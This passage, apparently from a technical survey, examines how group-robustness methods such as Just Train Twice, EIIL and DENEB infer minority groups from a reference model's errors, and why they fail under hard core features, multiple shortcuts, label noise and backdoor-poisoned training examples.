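In the lower half of the table, colour is equally reliable in both environments but the digit's reliability differs, so an invariant learner should rely on colour and ignore the digit. Colour gives the right label for only 10% of the test images, whereas a classifier that read the digits would score about 95% at this noise level. Here EIIL hurts performance on a dataset where standard training already worked.

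A large IRM penalty shows only that the reference model relies on something that sometimes disagrees with the label, which may not be a spurious feature. By the same arithmetic as before, the penalty on the best split is about 7.8 for the reference model that uses digits and 2.24 for the one that uses colours.

Ease of learning, the usual argument for premise 1, doesn't explain this failure. The colours and the digits look the same at every noise level, so they are presumably about equally easy to extract, yet the reference model switches from relying on one to relying on the other. The noise level changes how well each predicts the label. In Waterbirds the bird is the more predictive feature, so EIIL depends on stopping the network before it learns to use the bird. Stopping earlier might also have kept the reference model relying on colour at low noise.

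At 25% noise, the reference model probably wasn't a pure colour classifier either. A network that combined both features optimally would be more confident when they agreed, but when they conflicted it would still follow the colour, which is right 85% of the time, against 75% for the digit. It would therefore misclassify exactly the images with misleading colours. This may be why EIIL did about as well with the trained reference (68.4%) as with the hand-coded one (68.0%), and it suggests that premise 2 can partly fail without changing the error set.

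That tolerance has a limit. In a small regression problem, Creager and colleagues built reference models that mixed a core and a spurious variable in chosen proportions. EIIL recovered the correct relationship only when the mixture was mostly spurious. Creager's doctoral thesis, *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), describes the method as replacing the assumption that environment labels are available with the assumption that the reference model is *not* robust to the changes that matter.

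### Learning the split and the model together

Later methods try to reduce this dependence by revising the split as training goes on. Creager had tried a simple version, running EIIL repeatedly, and found it unstable. He credits Mishra and Liu with making repeated inference work in 2022.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, describe a method called EDNIL that trains two models in alternation. One is an ordinary IRM model, and the other infers the environments, using a separate output layer, or *head*, for each. Every example goes to the head that predicts its label best, and training then makes the heads more different from one another. On Colored MNIST, one head might learn that red means class 1 and another that red means class 0.

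Two extra terms in the loss restrict the split. One keeps the environments independent of the label, which prevents a useless split into one environment per class. The other keeps the IRM model's average loss similar across environments, so that the split doesn't exploit a feature the model already treats as stable. EDNIL still starts from a network trained in the standard way, but Huang and colleagues report that its results depend less on that network than EIIL's do.

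An older method, heterogeneous risk minimisation, treats the data as a mixture of groups that differ in how the spurious features relate to the label. It alternates between clustering the examples and training the invariant model. It assumes that the inputs are already meaningful features, so it doesn't suit raw images or text. Its successor, KerHRM, removes that restriction with the neural tangent kernel, but Huang and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding for large pretrained networks.

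These methods no longer have to start with a strongly biased reference model, but they need assumptions about the environments. Huang and colleagues adopt two conditions. Knowing the environment should add nothing to what the core feature reveals about the label, but it should add something to what the spurious feature reveals. In Colored MNIST, splitting by whether the colour misleads satisfies both conditions if the digit is the core feature, but splitting by whether the label was flipped satisfies them equally well if colour is the core feature. The conditions alone aren't enough to choose between these splits. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that learning invariant features from unpartitioned data is impossible without further assumptions or information. Their method, which also learns the split and the model jointly, therefore takes auxiliary information as an input, and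 Huang and colleagues object that people still have to choose and check this information.

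## When the core feature is hard, or is learned alongside the spurious one

Premise 3 is that the reference model makes errors because the spurious feature misleads it, but a model can also make them because the task is hard, even if every label is correct. MultiNLI is a good dataset to check for this, since deciding whether one sentence follows from another is much harder than telling a gull from a wren.

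### The MultiNLI error set

Standard training does worst on pairs where the second sentence contains a negation word but neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. These "neutral" pairs with negation are 1.0% of the training data. Liu and colleagues report that the error set $E$ of Just Train Twice contains 67.1% of them, but that they make up only 2.2% of $E$. The size of $E$ is not a published figure, but it follows from these three numbers by arithmetic:

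$$\frac{|E|}{n}=\frac{\text{recall}\times\text{share of the data}}{\text{precision}}=\frac{0.671\times1.0\%}{2.2\%}\approx30\%$$

That is about 63,000 of the 206,175 training pairs, and only about 1,400 of them belong to the worst group. The enrichment and test accuracy below come from Liu and colleagues. The other two columns are calculated and rounded.

| Group | Enrichment | Share of $E$ | Part of the group in $E$ | Test accuracy, standard training |
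|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, negation | 2.2 | 2% | 67% | 67.9% |
| Contradiction, no negation | 1.35 | 38% | 41% | 77.0% |
| Follows, negation | 1.14 | 1% | 35% | 80.4% |
| Neutral, no negation | 1.07 | 35% | 33% | 81.8% |
| Follows, no negation | 0.73 | 24% | 22% | 86.1% |
| Contradiction, negation | 0.19 | 1% | 6% | 94.5% |

The reference model uses negation words. It misses 6% of the contradictions that contain one and 41% of those that don't, so premise 1 holds. But about 96% of the pairs in $E$ contain no negation word. The absence of negation makes a contradiction only slightly less likely, so it can't explain many of these errors.

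Most of them are probably just hard sentence pairs. The reference model was a BERT trained for only two passes with plain SGD, whereas the second model used AdamW, the standard optimiser for BERT. The reference model still misclassified 30% of its training data, so it had a lot left to learn about the task.

Some of these pairs may have misled the model through a different spurious feature. Sanh and colleagues read a small model's most confident errors on the same kind of data and found heavy word overlap in 43% of them. The groups in the table only track negation, so they can't separate pairs with misleading word overlap from pairs that are inherently difficult.

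By the formula of Garg and colleagues, a reference model that departs from the spurious attribute on 2% of the examples makes 72% of its errors on a minority group that makes up 5% of the data. If the model departs on 30% of the examples, roughly the error rate here, that share falls to 11%.

Such a large error set also limits how much the second model can gain. After Just Train Twice repeats $E$ six times, the worst group's share of the training data rises from 1.0% to about 1.7%, compared with a rise from 1.2% to about 16% on Waterbirds. Among pairs with a negation word, the share of contradictions falls from 76% to just over half. It is only about 36% among the other pairs, so negation still predicts contradiction.

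This fits the modest gain in worst-group accuracy, from 67.9% to 72.6%, which closes less than half of the gap to group DRO's 77.7%. Even that gain disappeared when Idrissi and colleagues gave the methods equal tuning budgets.

### Parities and staircases

On MultiNLI it is hard to tell why the reference model got a given pair wrong. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built a dataset in *Complexity Matters* where the reasons are easier to separate. Each input is a list of $+1$s and $-1$s. One block of positions determines the core feature, another determines the spurious feature, and the rest are random. The label always equals the core feature, so there is no label noise.

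The *correlation strength* $\lambda$ is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. At $\lambda=0.5$ the spurious feature is uninformative, and at $\lambda=0.9$ the minority is 10% of the data. (In Just Train Twice, $\lambda$ was the repetition factor, and in LaBonte and Muthukumar it was the minority share.)

Both features are functions of one of two types:

- A *parity* of degree $d$ is the product of $d$ values. It is $+1$ when an even number of them are $-1$.
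- A *staircase* of degree $d$ adds up $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+\dots$, ending with the product of all $d$ values. It is $+1$ if the total is at least zero and $-1$ otherwise.

Qiu and colleagues measure complexity by how long gradient-based training takes to learn a function, which is the first of the four meanings of "easy" above. This time grows exponentially with the degree $d$ for parities, but only polynomially for staircases.

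Parities and staircases also differ in whether partial knowledge helps. Knowing all but one of the values in a parity gives no information about the product. In a staircase of degree 3, $x_1$ alone gives the right answer three times out of four, and a network that has learned $x_1$ can build on it to learn $x_1x_2$. The staircase is named after the resulting learning curve, which rises in steps. Qiu and colleagues consider staircases closer to real data because they can be learned gradually.

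With a spurious parity of degree 4 and a core parity of degree 10, the network learns the spurious feature completely while it has still learned nothing about the core feature. Its errors at that point are the minority examples, so all three premises hold and Just Train Twice identifies those examples.

### Why the staircase breaks the method

The counterexample uses a spurious staircase of degree 10, a core staircase of degree 14, $\lambda=0.9$ and 60,000 training examples. The spurious feature is simpler here too, but the network never relies on it alone during training.

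The formulas in the paper's appendix suggest why. The correlation between a single step of a staircase and the label measures how strongly the label drives the network to learn that step. If we treat both functions as balanced, this correlation is 0.21 for each step of the core staircase and 0.20 for each step of the spurious one. Each spurious step has more weight in its own function, 0.25 against 0.21, but the imperfect correlation between the spurious feature and the label multiplies this weight by $2\lambda-1=0.8$. So the network starts learning both staircases at about the same pace.

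An early network has therefore partly learned both features, and its incomplete version of the core feature can cause errors. For example, in a core staircase of degree 3 with the values $(+1,-1,+1)$, the sum is $1-1-1=-1$, so the label is $-1$, but the first step alone gives $+1$. A network that has learned only the first steps may misclassify this example even if the spurious feature agrees with the label. Premise 2 fails because the model relies on part of the core feature, and premise 3 fails because that part sometimes causes the errors.

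Qiu and colleagues measured the overlap between the inferred and the true minority with the *Jaccard score*, the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either. They inferred the groups again after each pass of the reference model's training. The score never reached 0.5 on the staircase data or on "hard Domino" with $\lambda=0.95$. Each hard Domino image combines two photographs, one of a cat or a dog (the core feature) and one of a truck or a car (the spurious feature).

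An error set that scores below 0.5 can still help. By the approximate counts given earlier, the Waterbirds error set of Just Train Twice would score only about 0.31, yet worst-group accuracy rose by 14 points. Worst-group accuracy after retraining is the better test. Qiu and colleagues favored the methods by using the best inferred group from all of the early-stopped models. After upsampling, worst-group accuracy was 42% on the staircase data and 53% on hard Domino, about what guessing would give, and they report no improvement over the model before upsampling.

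They also compared end results by *core correlation*, measured on balanced data. It is 1 if the network's answer always matches the core feature and 0 if the network guesses. (A core correlation of $c$ corresponds to an accuracy of $(1+c)/2$.)

| Training | Hard staircase | Hard Domino |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, on data without the correlation | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Standard, on the biased data | 0.56 | 0.375 |
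| Best of four debiasing methods | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Worst of four debiasing methods | −0.31 | −0.22 |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 0.62 | 0.55 |

All four debiasing methods did worse than leaving the biased network alone, and the worst did worse than guessing. One plausible cause is that the inferred group is full of examples where the first steps of the core staircase predict the wrong label. Repeating those examples many times would weaken or even reverse the relation between these steps and the label, and a network can't easily learn the later steps without the first ones. Retraining the last layer did help, but it used balanced data, which requires group labels.

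These datasets are artificial, and Qiu and colleagues designed them to be difficult for such methods. They object that the popular benchmarks are too easy, because the spurious features are much simpler than the core features. Both objections seem fair, and neither kind of dataset shows how often real data resemble it. Qiu and colleagues report that the inferred groups matched the true ones poorly on every real dataset they tested, including MultiNLI. They doubt that MultiNLI is a suitable test, because deleting a negation word can change what a sentence means, which would make negation partly a core feature.

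The theory of early learning already contains conditions that exclude such cases. Yang and colleagues prove in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) that the core feature's contribution to the early output is at most about $\sqrt2\,R_s/R_c$, where $R_s$ and $R_c$ are the noise-to-signal ratios of the spurious and the core feature. If the two features are equally noisy, this bound is about 1.4, which is too large to rule anything out. Fazla and Hashemi's condition, $\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c$, also fails for two equally strong features, even if the correlation is perfect.

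### Spurious features nearly as hard as the core

A spurious feature that is too hard for the reference model to isolate might be harmless for the same reason. Nam and colleagues' distinction between malignant and benign biases suggests this. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) similarly argues that not all spurious features hurt generalization, and hypothesizes that the harmful ones are the easy features that affect early training. If so, a definition based on early errors would miss only harmless features.

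The Boolean experiments partly contradict this. Qiu and colleagues trained a network on fresh examples at every step and recorded how many passes it needed to learn the core feature almost perfectly. Simpler spurious features generally delayed this learning more, but spurious features nearly as complex as the core feature also delayed it. The strength of the correlation made little difference up to about 0.8, after which the delay grew sharply.

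Their explanation for the effect of $\lambda$ starts with a network that already uses the spurious feature as well as possible, giving its answer a probability of $\lambda$. Each example pushes the network towards its label with a force of one minus the probability that the network gives that label:

- Majority examples are a share $\lambda$ of the data, and each pushes with a force of $1-\lambda$.
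- Minority examples are a share $1-\lambda$ of the data, and each pushes with a force of $\lambda$.

The total is $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$, compared with $\tfrac12$ for a network that has learned nothing and sees no correlation. The part of the network that still has to learn the core feature therefore receives only a fraction $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ of the usual gradient, which is 64% at $\lambda=0.8$, 36% at $0.9$ and 4% at $0.99$. With unlimited data, the smaller gradient only slows learning, and the network eventually learned the core feature even at $\lambda=0.99$, but with a limited dataset it lowers accuracy.

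On hard Domino, the correlation lowered accuracy on balanced data from 85% to about 69%, by the conversion above, even though telling trucks from cars is not trivial. So at some levels of difficulty, a spurious feature does real harm but early errors can't isolate it. Harder spurious features did hurt final performance less in a separate series of Domino experiments. Pretrained networks were also much less sensitive to the spurious feature, whatever its complexity, and most reference models on the standard benchmarks start from pretrained weights.

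### Spurious features learned late

The network might begin to use a still harder spurious feature only after the reference model has stopped training. On Waterbirds, the reference model of Just Train Twice trains for 60 passes, and the second model can train for up to 300. A feature that the network picks up after pass 60 does not affect $E$, so the weights do not counteract it, and the implicit definition would not count it as spurious.

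A documented case of this in real data is hard to find. The closest evidence is from medical imaging, and it concerns depth within the network rather than time in training. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares two ResNet-18 networks trained on nearly identical images, except that one training set contains an artificial shortcut that always accompanies the disease. Classifiers attached to the intermediate layers show at what depth each network becomes confident.

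When the shortcut was noise spread over the whole image, the network became overconfident in its earliest layers. Localized shortcuts had little effect until the later layers. The proposed explanation is that diffuse noise consists of low-level features, which need little further processing.

Features that need more layers may well take longer to learn, but the experiment doesn't measure that. The shortcut is also perfectly correlated with the disease, so the training data contain no minority examples for the reference model's error set to include.

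Late-learned spurious features are therefore a gap in the definition whose practical size is unknown.

### Several spurious features at once

Real datasets may also contain more than one spurious feature. Suppose that in a set of photographs the background agrees with the label 95% of the time and a watermark agrees 90% of the time, and that the two are independent given the label. A reference model that combines them optimally will predict the label that matches the background whenever they conflict, because the background is more reliable.

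| Misleading features | Share of data | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85.5% | correct |
| Watermark only | 9.5% | correct |
| Background only | 4.5% | wrong |
| Both | 0.5% | wrong |

The error set $E$ is exactly the 5% of photographs with a misleading background. The watermark is misleading in 10% of $E$ and in 10% of the whole dataset, so photographs with a misleading watermark have an enrichment of 1. We therefore can't tell from the model's errors that it uses the watermark.

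Repeating $E$ 19 times makes the background right in exactly half of the reweighted data, while the watermark is still right in 90% of it. The watermark is now the best shortcut available to the second model, which may rely on it more than a standard model would.

According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), Li and colleagues documented this kind of effect in 2023 under the name Whac-a-Mole, in which mitigating one shortcut amplifies reliance on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* is about a different correction, in which someone edits the suspected shortcut in each input, for example by replacing the background or removing a watermark, and trains the model to give the same answer with and without the edit. If the edits cover every shortcut, the trained model depends on the core feature alone. An error set has a similar coverage problem, because it can correct at most for the features that caused the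 reference model's errors.

Shortcuts can also compete when no correction is applied. *MiMu* (2025) compares networks trained on images with a background shortcut, with watermarks, or with both, and tests them on images with altered backgrounds. Networks trained with only the background shortcut did worst, those with only watermarks did best, and those with both fell in between, apparently because the watermarks reduced their reliance on the background. A reference model trained on data with both shortcuts would therefore detect misleading backgrounds less reliably than one trained on data with only the background shortcut.

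Some methods treat different shortcuts separately. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, describes a method that replaces the single output classifier with several, trained to mitigate different shortcuts. An error set instead groups together every example the model got wrong, whichever feature was responsible.

### Upweighting hard examples anyway

Extra training on hard examples may be useful whatever makes them hard, in which case the reason for an error doesn't matter much. *Investigating the Impact of Hard Samples on Accuracy Reveals In-class Data Imbalance* (2024) provides some evidence for this. It identifies hard examples, class by class, from the point at which a partly trained network fails on them. Raising their proportion in the training set improved accuracy on the whole test set, mostly through better accuracy on other hard examples.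 Adding easy examples lowered accuracy on the hard ones. In this respect hard examples behave like a small group, even though no spurious feature defines them.

Including some majority examples also seems to do little harm when the list is short. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flags the Waterbirds training images on which a fully trained network's predictions are fragile. The flagged set contains 70.4% of the minority examples, but only 36.6% of its images belong to the minority (about 169 minority images and 293 majority ones). Rebalancing with these flags raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. The paper argues that mistakenly upweighting a majority example is far less damaging than missing a minority one.

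That argument depends on the proportions. Here the false alarms outnumber the correct ones by less than two to one, whereas the MultiNLI error set contains about 44 pairs from other groups for every pair from the worst group. CVaR DRO is the most direct form of upweighting hard examples. Its best setting on MultiNLI selected the half of the data with the highest loss at each step, but it beat standard training by only 0.1 points on the worst group. Liu and colleagues found that the worst group's share of the extra weight shrank as training went on.

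The staircase and Domino results weaken the reply more, because there the extra weight did damage. This may be because Waterbirds has an easy core feature, at least for a pretrained network, so a few hundred unnecessary repetitions don't stop the network from recognising birds. When the core feature is hard to learn, the repeated examples can distort the evidence the network needs to learn it.

*HSFM* (2026) accepts the reply fully and drops the idea of a minority. For each class, it takes the validation examples with the highest loss, then adjusts training so that the classifier does well on them. Choosing examples separately for each class prevents a rare class from filling the list, as toxic comments did in CivilComments. The method makes no assumption about the type of spurious correlation, so the list doesn't show which feature is spurious, or whether any feature is.

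## Mislabelled and poisoned examples in the error set

Extra training on hard examples can help regardless of why they are hard, but only if their labels are correct. Repeating a mislabelled example trains the second model to reproduce the annotator's mistake. An error set collects mislabelled examples as readily as minority examples, so label noise is the clearest case of premise 3 failing.

### Why a wrong label looks like a minority example

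Two Waterbirds pictures with land backgrounds might both be labelled "waterbird", although one shows a gull in a forest and the other shows a mislabelled wren. A reference model that relies on the background predicts "landbird" for both, so both have a high loss and enter the error set $E$. The network also fits both late in training, since few other pictures support either label.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* that two bodies of research draw opposite conclusions from an example's loss. Work on noisy labels assumes that a low-loss example probably has a correct label. In Co-teaching, for instance, two networks train side by side and each passes only its low-loss examples to the other. Work on group robustness assumes that a high-loss example is probably free of the spurious feature, and gives it extra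 weight.

The same disagreement exists over confident mistakes on examples that a model hasn't trained on. Utama and colleagues treat these mistakes as evidence of a shortcut, as does the later method XRM, while tools that search datasets for annotation errors flag the examples as probably mislabelled. Holding the examples out keeps the model from memorising their labels, but the resulting errors can include both mislabelled examples and correctly labelled ones that the shortcut gets wrong.

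Early stopping and generalised cross-entropy, used here to bias a reference model, are also standard defences against wrong labels. Learning from Failure trains its reference model with generalised cross-entropy, then gives the most weight to the examples that model fits worst. These include mislabelled examples, whose influence the loss was designed to reduce.

A better reference model doesn't keep mislabelled examples out of the error set. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) observe in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* that a noise-robust model still gets these examples "wrong", because its correct predictions disagree with their labels. If a reference model recognised every bird perfectly, its error set would contain only mislabelled examples.

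### One per cent of wrong labels on Waterbirds

*Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Duboudin, Dellandréa and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that 3.3% of the labels in widely used datasets are wrong. Randomly flipping only 1% of the Waterbirds training labels would mislabel about 48 images, compared with 56 real waterbirds on land.

About 35 of the 48 flipped labels turn landbirds on land, the largest group, into "waterbirds". About 11 turn waterbirds on water into "landbirds", and only two or three fall on the minority groups. If the reference model of Just Train Twice makes the same predictions as before, about 45 of the 48 mislabelled images enter $E$, along with 49 correctly labelled waterbirds on land. The method then repeats every image in $E$ 100 times, which raises the share of wrong labels in the training data from 1% to about 13%.

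The effect is much worse for landbirds on land. The second model trains on about 3,900 copies of such pictures with the right label and 3,500 with the wrong one, so nearly half are mislabelled. The wrong copies come from only 35 pictures, which the model might memorise without changing how it classifies other landbirds, but the strong weight penalty makes memorising harder.

The usual diagnostics would improve, as with the 200 mislabelled landbirds imagined earlier. If groups are defined by the recorded label, the share of "waterbirds on land" in $E$ rises from 19% to about 28%. Oh and colleagues avoid this by defining groups with the true label, which is unavailable when the labels are noisy.

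### Experiments with flipped labels

Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, ran the published code for three methods with its original settings while flipping a growing share of the training labels. They ran Just Train Twice on Waterbirds, and Learning from Failure and Disen on ten-colour Colored MNIST. Disen is a successor to Learning from Failure that mixes the internal features of different images. All three methods fell below standard training as the noise increased. A fourth method, which weights examples by a score that doesn't use the recorded label, stayed above standard training.

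In a second set of experiments, Ahn and Yun tuned the methods on validation data that was biased and noisy and had no group labels. The table gives percentage accuracy on unbiased test images, and DENEB is their proposed method. The percentages in the headings are the minority share and the share of images that received a random label. The last two columns have 10% noise.

| Method | Colored MNIST (1%, 10%) | Colored MNIST (5%, 50%) | Corrupted CIFAR-10 (1%, 10%) | Photographs of actions | Photographs of faces |
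|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 39.24 | 70.13 | 25.43 | 54.37 | 71.38 |
| Learning from Failure | 29.87 | 57.97 | 24.51 | 53.62 | 54.35 |
| Just Train Twice | 63.24 | 77.16 | 23.75 | 55.67 | 70.18 |
| EIIL | 24.53 | 42.25 | 20.30 | – | – |
| DENEB | 91.81 | 94.55 | 26.05 | 62.30 | 75.24 |

Learning from Failure and EIIL did worse than standard training wherever Ahn and Yun tested them. Just Train Twice was an exception on Colored MNIST, where it gained 24 points even though wrong labels outnumbered minority images by about nine to one.

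The number of classes may explain this. With 10% noise and ten classes, an image of a 3 in the colour of 3 has the label "3" 91% of the time and each of the other nine labels 1% of the time. If all the wrongly labelled images enter $E$, no wrong label becomes as common as the right one until $\lambda$ reaches 91. In a two-class problem with the same noise, half of the random labels happen to be right, so about 5% of the labels are wrong. These all name the one other class, which becomes as common as the right one when $\lambda$ is about 19. The wrong labels also don't favour colour over shape, since both indicate the same class and the label contradicts it, whereas the minority images do favour shape. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because Just Train Twice lost slightly on Corrupted CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes.

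### How Learning from Failure collapses

Duboudin and colleagues ran a simpler test. They coloured every MNIST image by class, so that there was no minority, and gave 1% of the images a random label. The test data followed the same rules. Standard training is almost as good as possible here, so a debiasing method has nothing to fix.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 99.2% |
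| Just Train Twice | 99.3% |
| Disen | 99.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 63.9% |

The accuracy of Learning from Failure peaked at the very start of training, then collapsed within a few iterations and never recovered. Duboudin and colleagues connect the collapse to the growing weight on unusual examples, which is plausible given the weight formula.

Let $b$ be the reference model's loss on a correctly labelled image, $d$ the final classifier's loss on it, and $p$ the probability that the final classifier gives to its label. The image pushes the final classifier towards the label with a force of

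$$W(1-p)=\frac{b\,(1-p)}{b+d}$$

Since $d=-\log p$ is never smaller than $1-p$, this force can't exceed $b$. In this dataset colour always matches the true class, so the reference model soon fits the correctly labelled images almost perfectly. Suppose $b$ has fallen to 0.0001 for these images. The 991 correctly labelled images out of 1,000 then exert a total force of at most 0.1. The nine mislabelled images have weights well above one half and exert a total force of around six, so they dominate training.

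Correctly labelled images do not pull the classifier back. When it begins to misclassify one, $d$ rises and the image's weight falls, so the force stays below $b$ however wrong the prediction is. Just Train Twice limits the damage because its weight ratio is fixed at $\lambda$. Here $\lambda$ would have to reach about 1,000 before any wrong label became as common as the right one.

The collapse therefore depends on how the method turns errors into weights, as well as which examples the reference model gets wrong. Hwang and colleagues also report that SelecMix held up better under label noise than the methods they compared it with, and suggest that this is because blending images makes training more robust.

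### Poisoned examples

Random mistakes are fairly harmless compared with deliberate ones. In a *poisoning attack*, an attacker inserts examples into the training data to teach the model an unwanted behaviour. One common form, the *backdoor*, makes the model misclassify any input that contains a particular pattern but behave normally on all others. The attacker can usually insert only a few such examples, so they are hard for the model to learn, like those of the minority.

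*Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested what Just Train Twice does with poisoned examples. The experiments used a ResNet-18 and three types of attack, with 1% or 2% of the training data poisoned on Waterbirds and CelebA. In every case, the error set $E$ contained 98% to 100% of the poisoned examples and 94% to 97% of the smallest group, but at most 10% of the examples in the largest groups.

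To measure the consequences, they compared the ordinary method with a version in which they removed the poisoned examples from $E$ by hand. Those examples stayed in the training data but received no extra weight. The table gives the results for a backdoor attack, which succeeds when the pattern makes the model misclassify a test image it would otherwise get right.

| Dataset | Error set | Attack success | Worst-group accuracy |
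|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | poisoned examples removed | 0.5% | 81.4% |
| Waterbirds | unchanged | 20.4% | 78.0% |
| CelebA | poisoned examples removed | 0.3% | 79.2% |
| CelebA | unchanged | 97.7% | 79.3% |

On CelebA, the repetition alone made an attack that had almost never worked succeed almost every time. Worst-group accuracy, the usual measure for these methods, was the same in both cases, so it did not reveal the change. The other attacks gained less. For one that targeted just five test images, success rose from 13.3% to 20.0%, a small difference over three runs.

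Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also tested GEORGE, a method that clusters a network's internal representations and treats the clusters as groups. Its smallest cluster on Waterbirds contained 98.5% of the poisoned examples and 93.4% of the waterbirds on land. The problem therefore also affects methods that don't use misclassification directly. However, the attacks assumed an attacker who knew which groups the model learns most easily, and a less informed one might be less effective.

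They also prove a limit on methods that select examples by loss. The setting has two classes and two values of the spurious attribute, and the poisoned examples are wrongly labelled members of the group that the reference model fits best. If the model gives that group's correct label an average probability of 0.98, it gives the wrong label 0.02. Assuming few poisons are present, this is lower than the average probability the model gives the correct label in any legitimate group, including the smallest.

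By the theorem, if the probabilities vary little within each group, poisoned examples will nearly always have a higher loss than minority examples. For this to hold in 90% of comparisons, the standard deviation has to be below about 12% of the gap between the two groups' averages. The theorem also assumes equal variances and independence.

Any rule that selects every example above some loss will include the poisons if it includes the minority, because the theorem implies that the poisons have the highest losses of all. Under the same assumptions, a rule that skipped the very highest losses could separate the two groups. But setting that cutoff requires knowing where the minority ends and the poisons begin, and the losses don't show which examples belong to which group.

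### Cleaning the data first

Removing suspicious examples before looking for the minority can remove minority examples too. Ahn and Yun tested several existing noisy-label filters on Colored MNIST. The filters removed nearly all of the roughly 5,000 mislabelled images, but also many of the clean minority images. When Ahn and Yun gave every minority image 50 times the normal weight, the filters kept those images and still removed the mislabelled ones. This shows that emphasising the minority before cleaning would work, but their version needed to know which images were in the minority.

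Defences against poisoning have the same side effect. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues applied EPIc, which repeatedly discards training examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest. It eventually removed nearly all the poisoned examples, and it removed examples from the smallest group at a similar rate. On a tenth of CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 54.8% when they prevented EPIc from discarding minority examples and 40.5% when they let it run normally. On Waterbirds, the drop in worst-group accuracy was between three and seven points, with a lot of variation between runs.

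Combining a poisoning defence with a group-robustness method didn't resolve the conflict. A strict defence left too few minority examples to upweight, and a lenient one left poisoned examples that the group-robustness method then amplified. Both methods pick out examples that are unlike the majority, and an example can be unlike the majority because its label is wrong or because its background is rare.

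### Prediction entropy

Separating the two requires a quantity other than the loss. The *entropy* of a prediction measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes, regardless of the recorded label. It is zero when one class gets all the probability and highest when every class gets the same amount.

Suppose a reference model adds up evidence from the background and the bird on the log-odds scale, with the background contributing 3 units and the bird 1. The next table shows the model's loss and prediction entropy for four pictures with land backgrounds.

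| Picture | Recorded label | Loss | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | landbird | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Landbird | waterbird (wrong) | 4.02 | 0.13 |
| Waterbird | waterbird | 2.13 | 0.53 |
| Waterbird | landbird (wrong) | 0.13 | 0.53 |

Choosing examples by loss selects the mislabelled landbird first and the real waterbird second, whereas choosing by entropy selects both waterbirds and neither landbird. Choosing by entropy therefore picks out the minority without favouring wrong labels, but it doesn't remove the wrong labels within the minority.

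DENEB uses this in three steps:

1. Train a reference model, and after a short warm-up restrict it to the examples with low loss. A Gaussian mixture model, which fits bell curves to the losses, chooses them again before each pass.
2. Compute the entropy of the reference model's prediction for every training example, and sample examples in proportion to it.
3. Train the final model on those samples with a method that tolerates noisy labels, such as generalised cross-entropy.

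The restriction in the first step is meant to leave only correctly labelled majority examples, and the last step deals with the wrong labels that remain. On Colored MNIST with 10% noise, the gain over standard training was more than 50 points. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with the same noise, it was 0.6 points, about the size of the variation between runs.

This separation assumes that the reference model's predictions are less certain for minority examples than for majority ones, which conflicts with premise 2. If the reference model in the table used only the background, its evidence would be 3 units for all four pictures, and the entropy would be identical. A conflict between bird and background can make the predictions less certain only if the model has learned something about birds. An entropy-based method therefore needs a reference model that has partly learned the core feature, while a loss-based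 method needs one that ignores it as far as possible.

### Predictive uncertainty

Oh and colleagues developed a similar method, END, with more attention to the quality of the uncertainty estimates. They point out that a network that has memorised a wrong label may become uncertain about that example, which would bring mislabelled examples back into the selection. They also note that neural networks tend to be overconfident, so a network may give a minority example a confident wrong answer with low entropy.

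END therefore trains its reference model with the mean absolute error, a loss that gives little weight to improbable labels, and adds a penalty on overconfidence. It also uses a Bayesian neural network, which represents uncertainty about its weights. As in Just Train Twice, the second model trains on resampled data, here with the most uncertain examples appearing more often.

A theorem supports using uncertainty rather than loss as the signal. It assumes a linear model, inputs made of binary features, and labels flipped with a probability $\eta$ below one half. With enough features, the most uncertain examples are very likely to be those whose features fit their true class worst, and the probability that such an example is mislabelled is at most $\eta$. Among examples with high loss, that probability is higher than $\eta$.

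The theorem uses a broad notion of a spurious feature, however. In Oh and colleagues' example, 98% of cows but only 5% of camels stand on green pasture, so a cow on pasture scores $+0.93$ on this feature and a cow in a desert scores $-0.93$. But the full score adds up every feature that differs between the classes, including the animal's shape. So an uncertain example is one that looks untypical of its class for any reason. Uncertainty can distinguish a wrong label from an unusual picture, but not a cow in a desert from a cow with an odd shape.

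Performance may also suffer when most labels are correct. Stromberg and colleagues report that END does well under heavy label noise but trails the best methods when there is little noise.

### Labels of similar examples

Stromberg and colleagues instead correct the labels before computing the error set. They replace each example's label with the majority label among its nearest neighbours, which they find using the internal representations of an already trained network. A method that retrains only the last layer on the errors can then proceed as usual.

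This works if examples of the same class lie close together in the representation. If the network had grouped the pictures by background instead, the neighbours of a waterbird on land would be landbirds, and the vote would change its correct label to "landbird". The correction would then delete the minority group, like the filters Ahn and Yun tested.

Stromberg and colleagues argue that trained networks usually cluster their representations by class, and that these representations are robust to some label noise, but their experiments focus on networks trained on clean labels. They also take the examples for retraining from the validation data. In the Waterbirds validation data, the background doesn't correlate with the type of bird, which makes the test easier than correcting the original training set.

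### Influence on a small clean set

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does not use the reference model's errors. Its method, GSR, estimates how much each training example would help on a small *target set* whose class and group labels people have checked.

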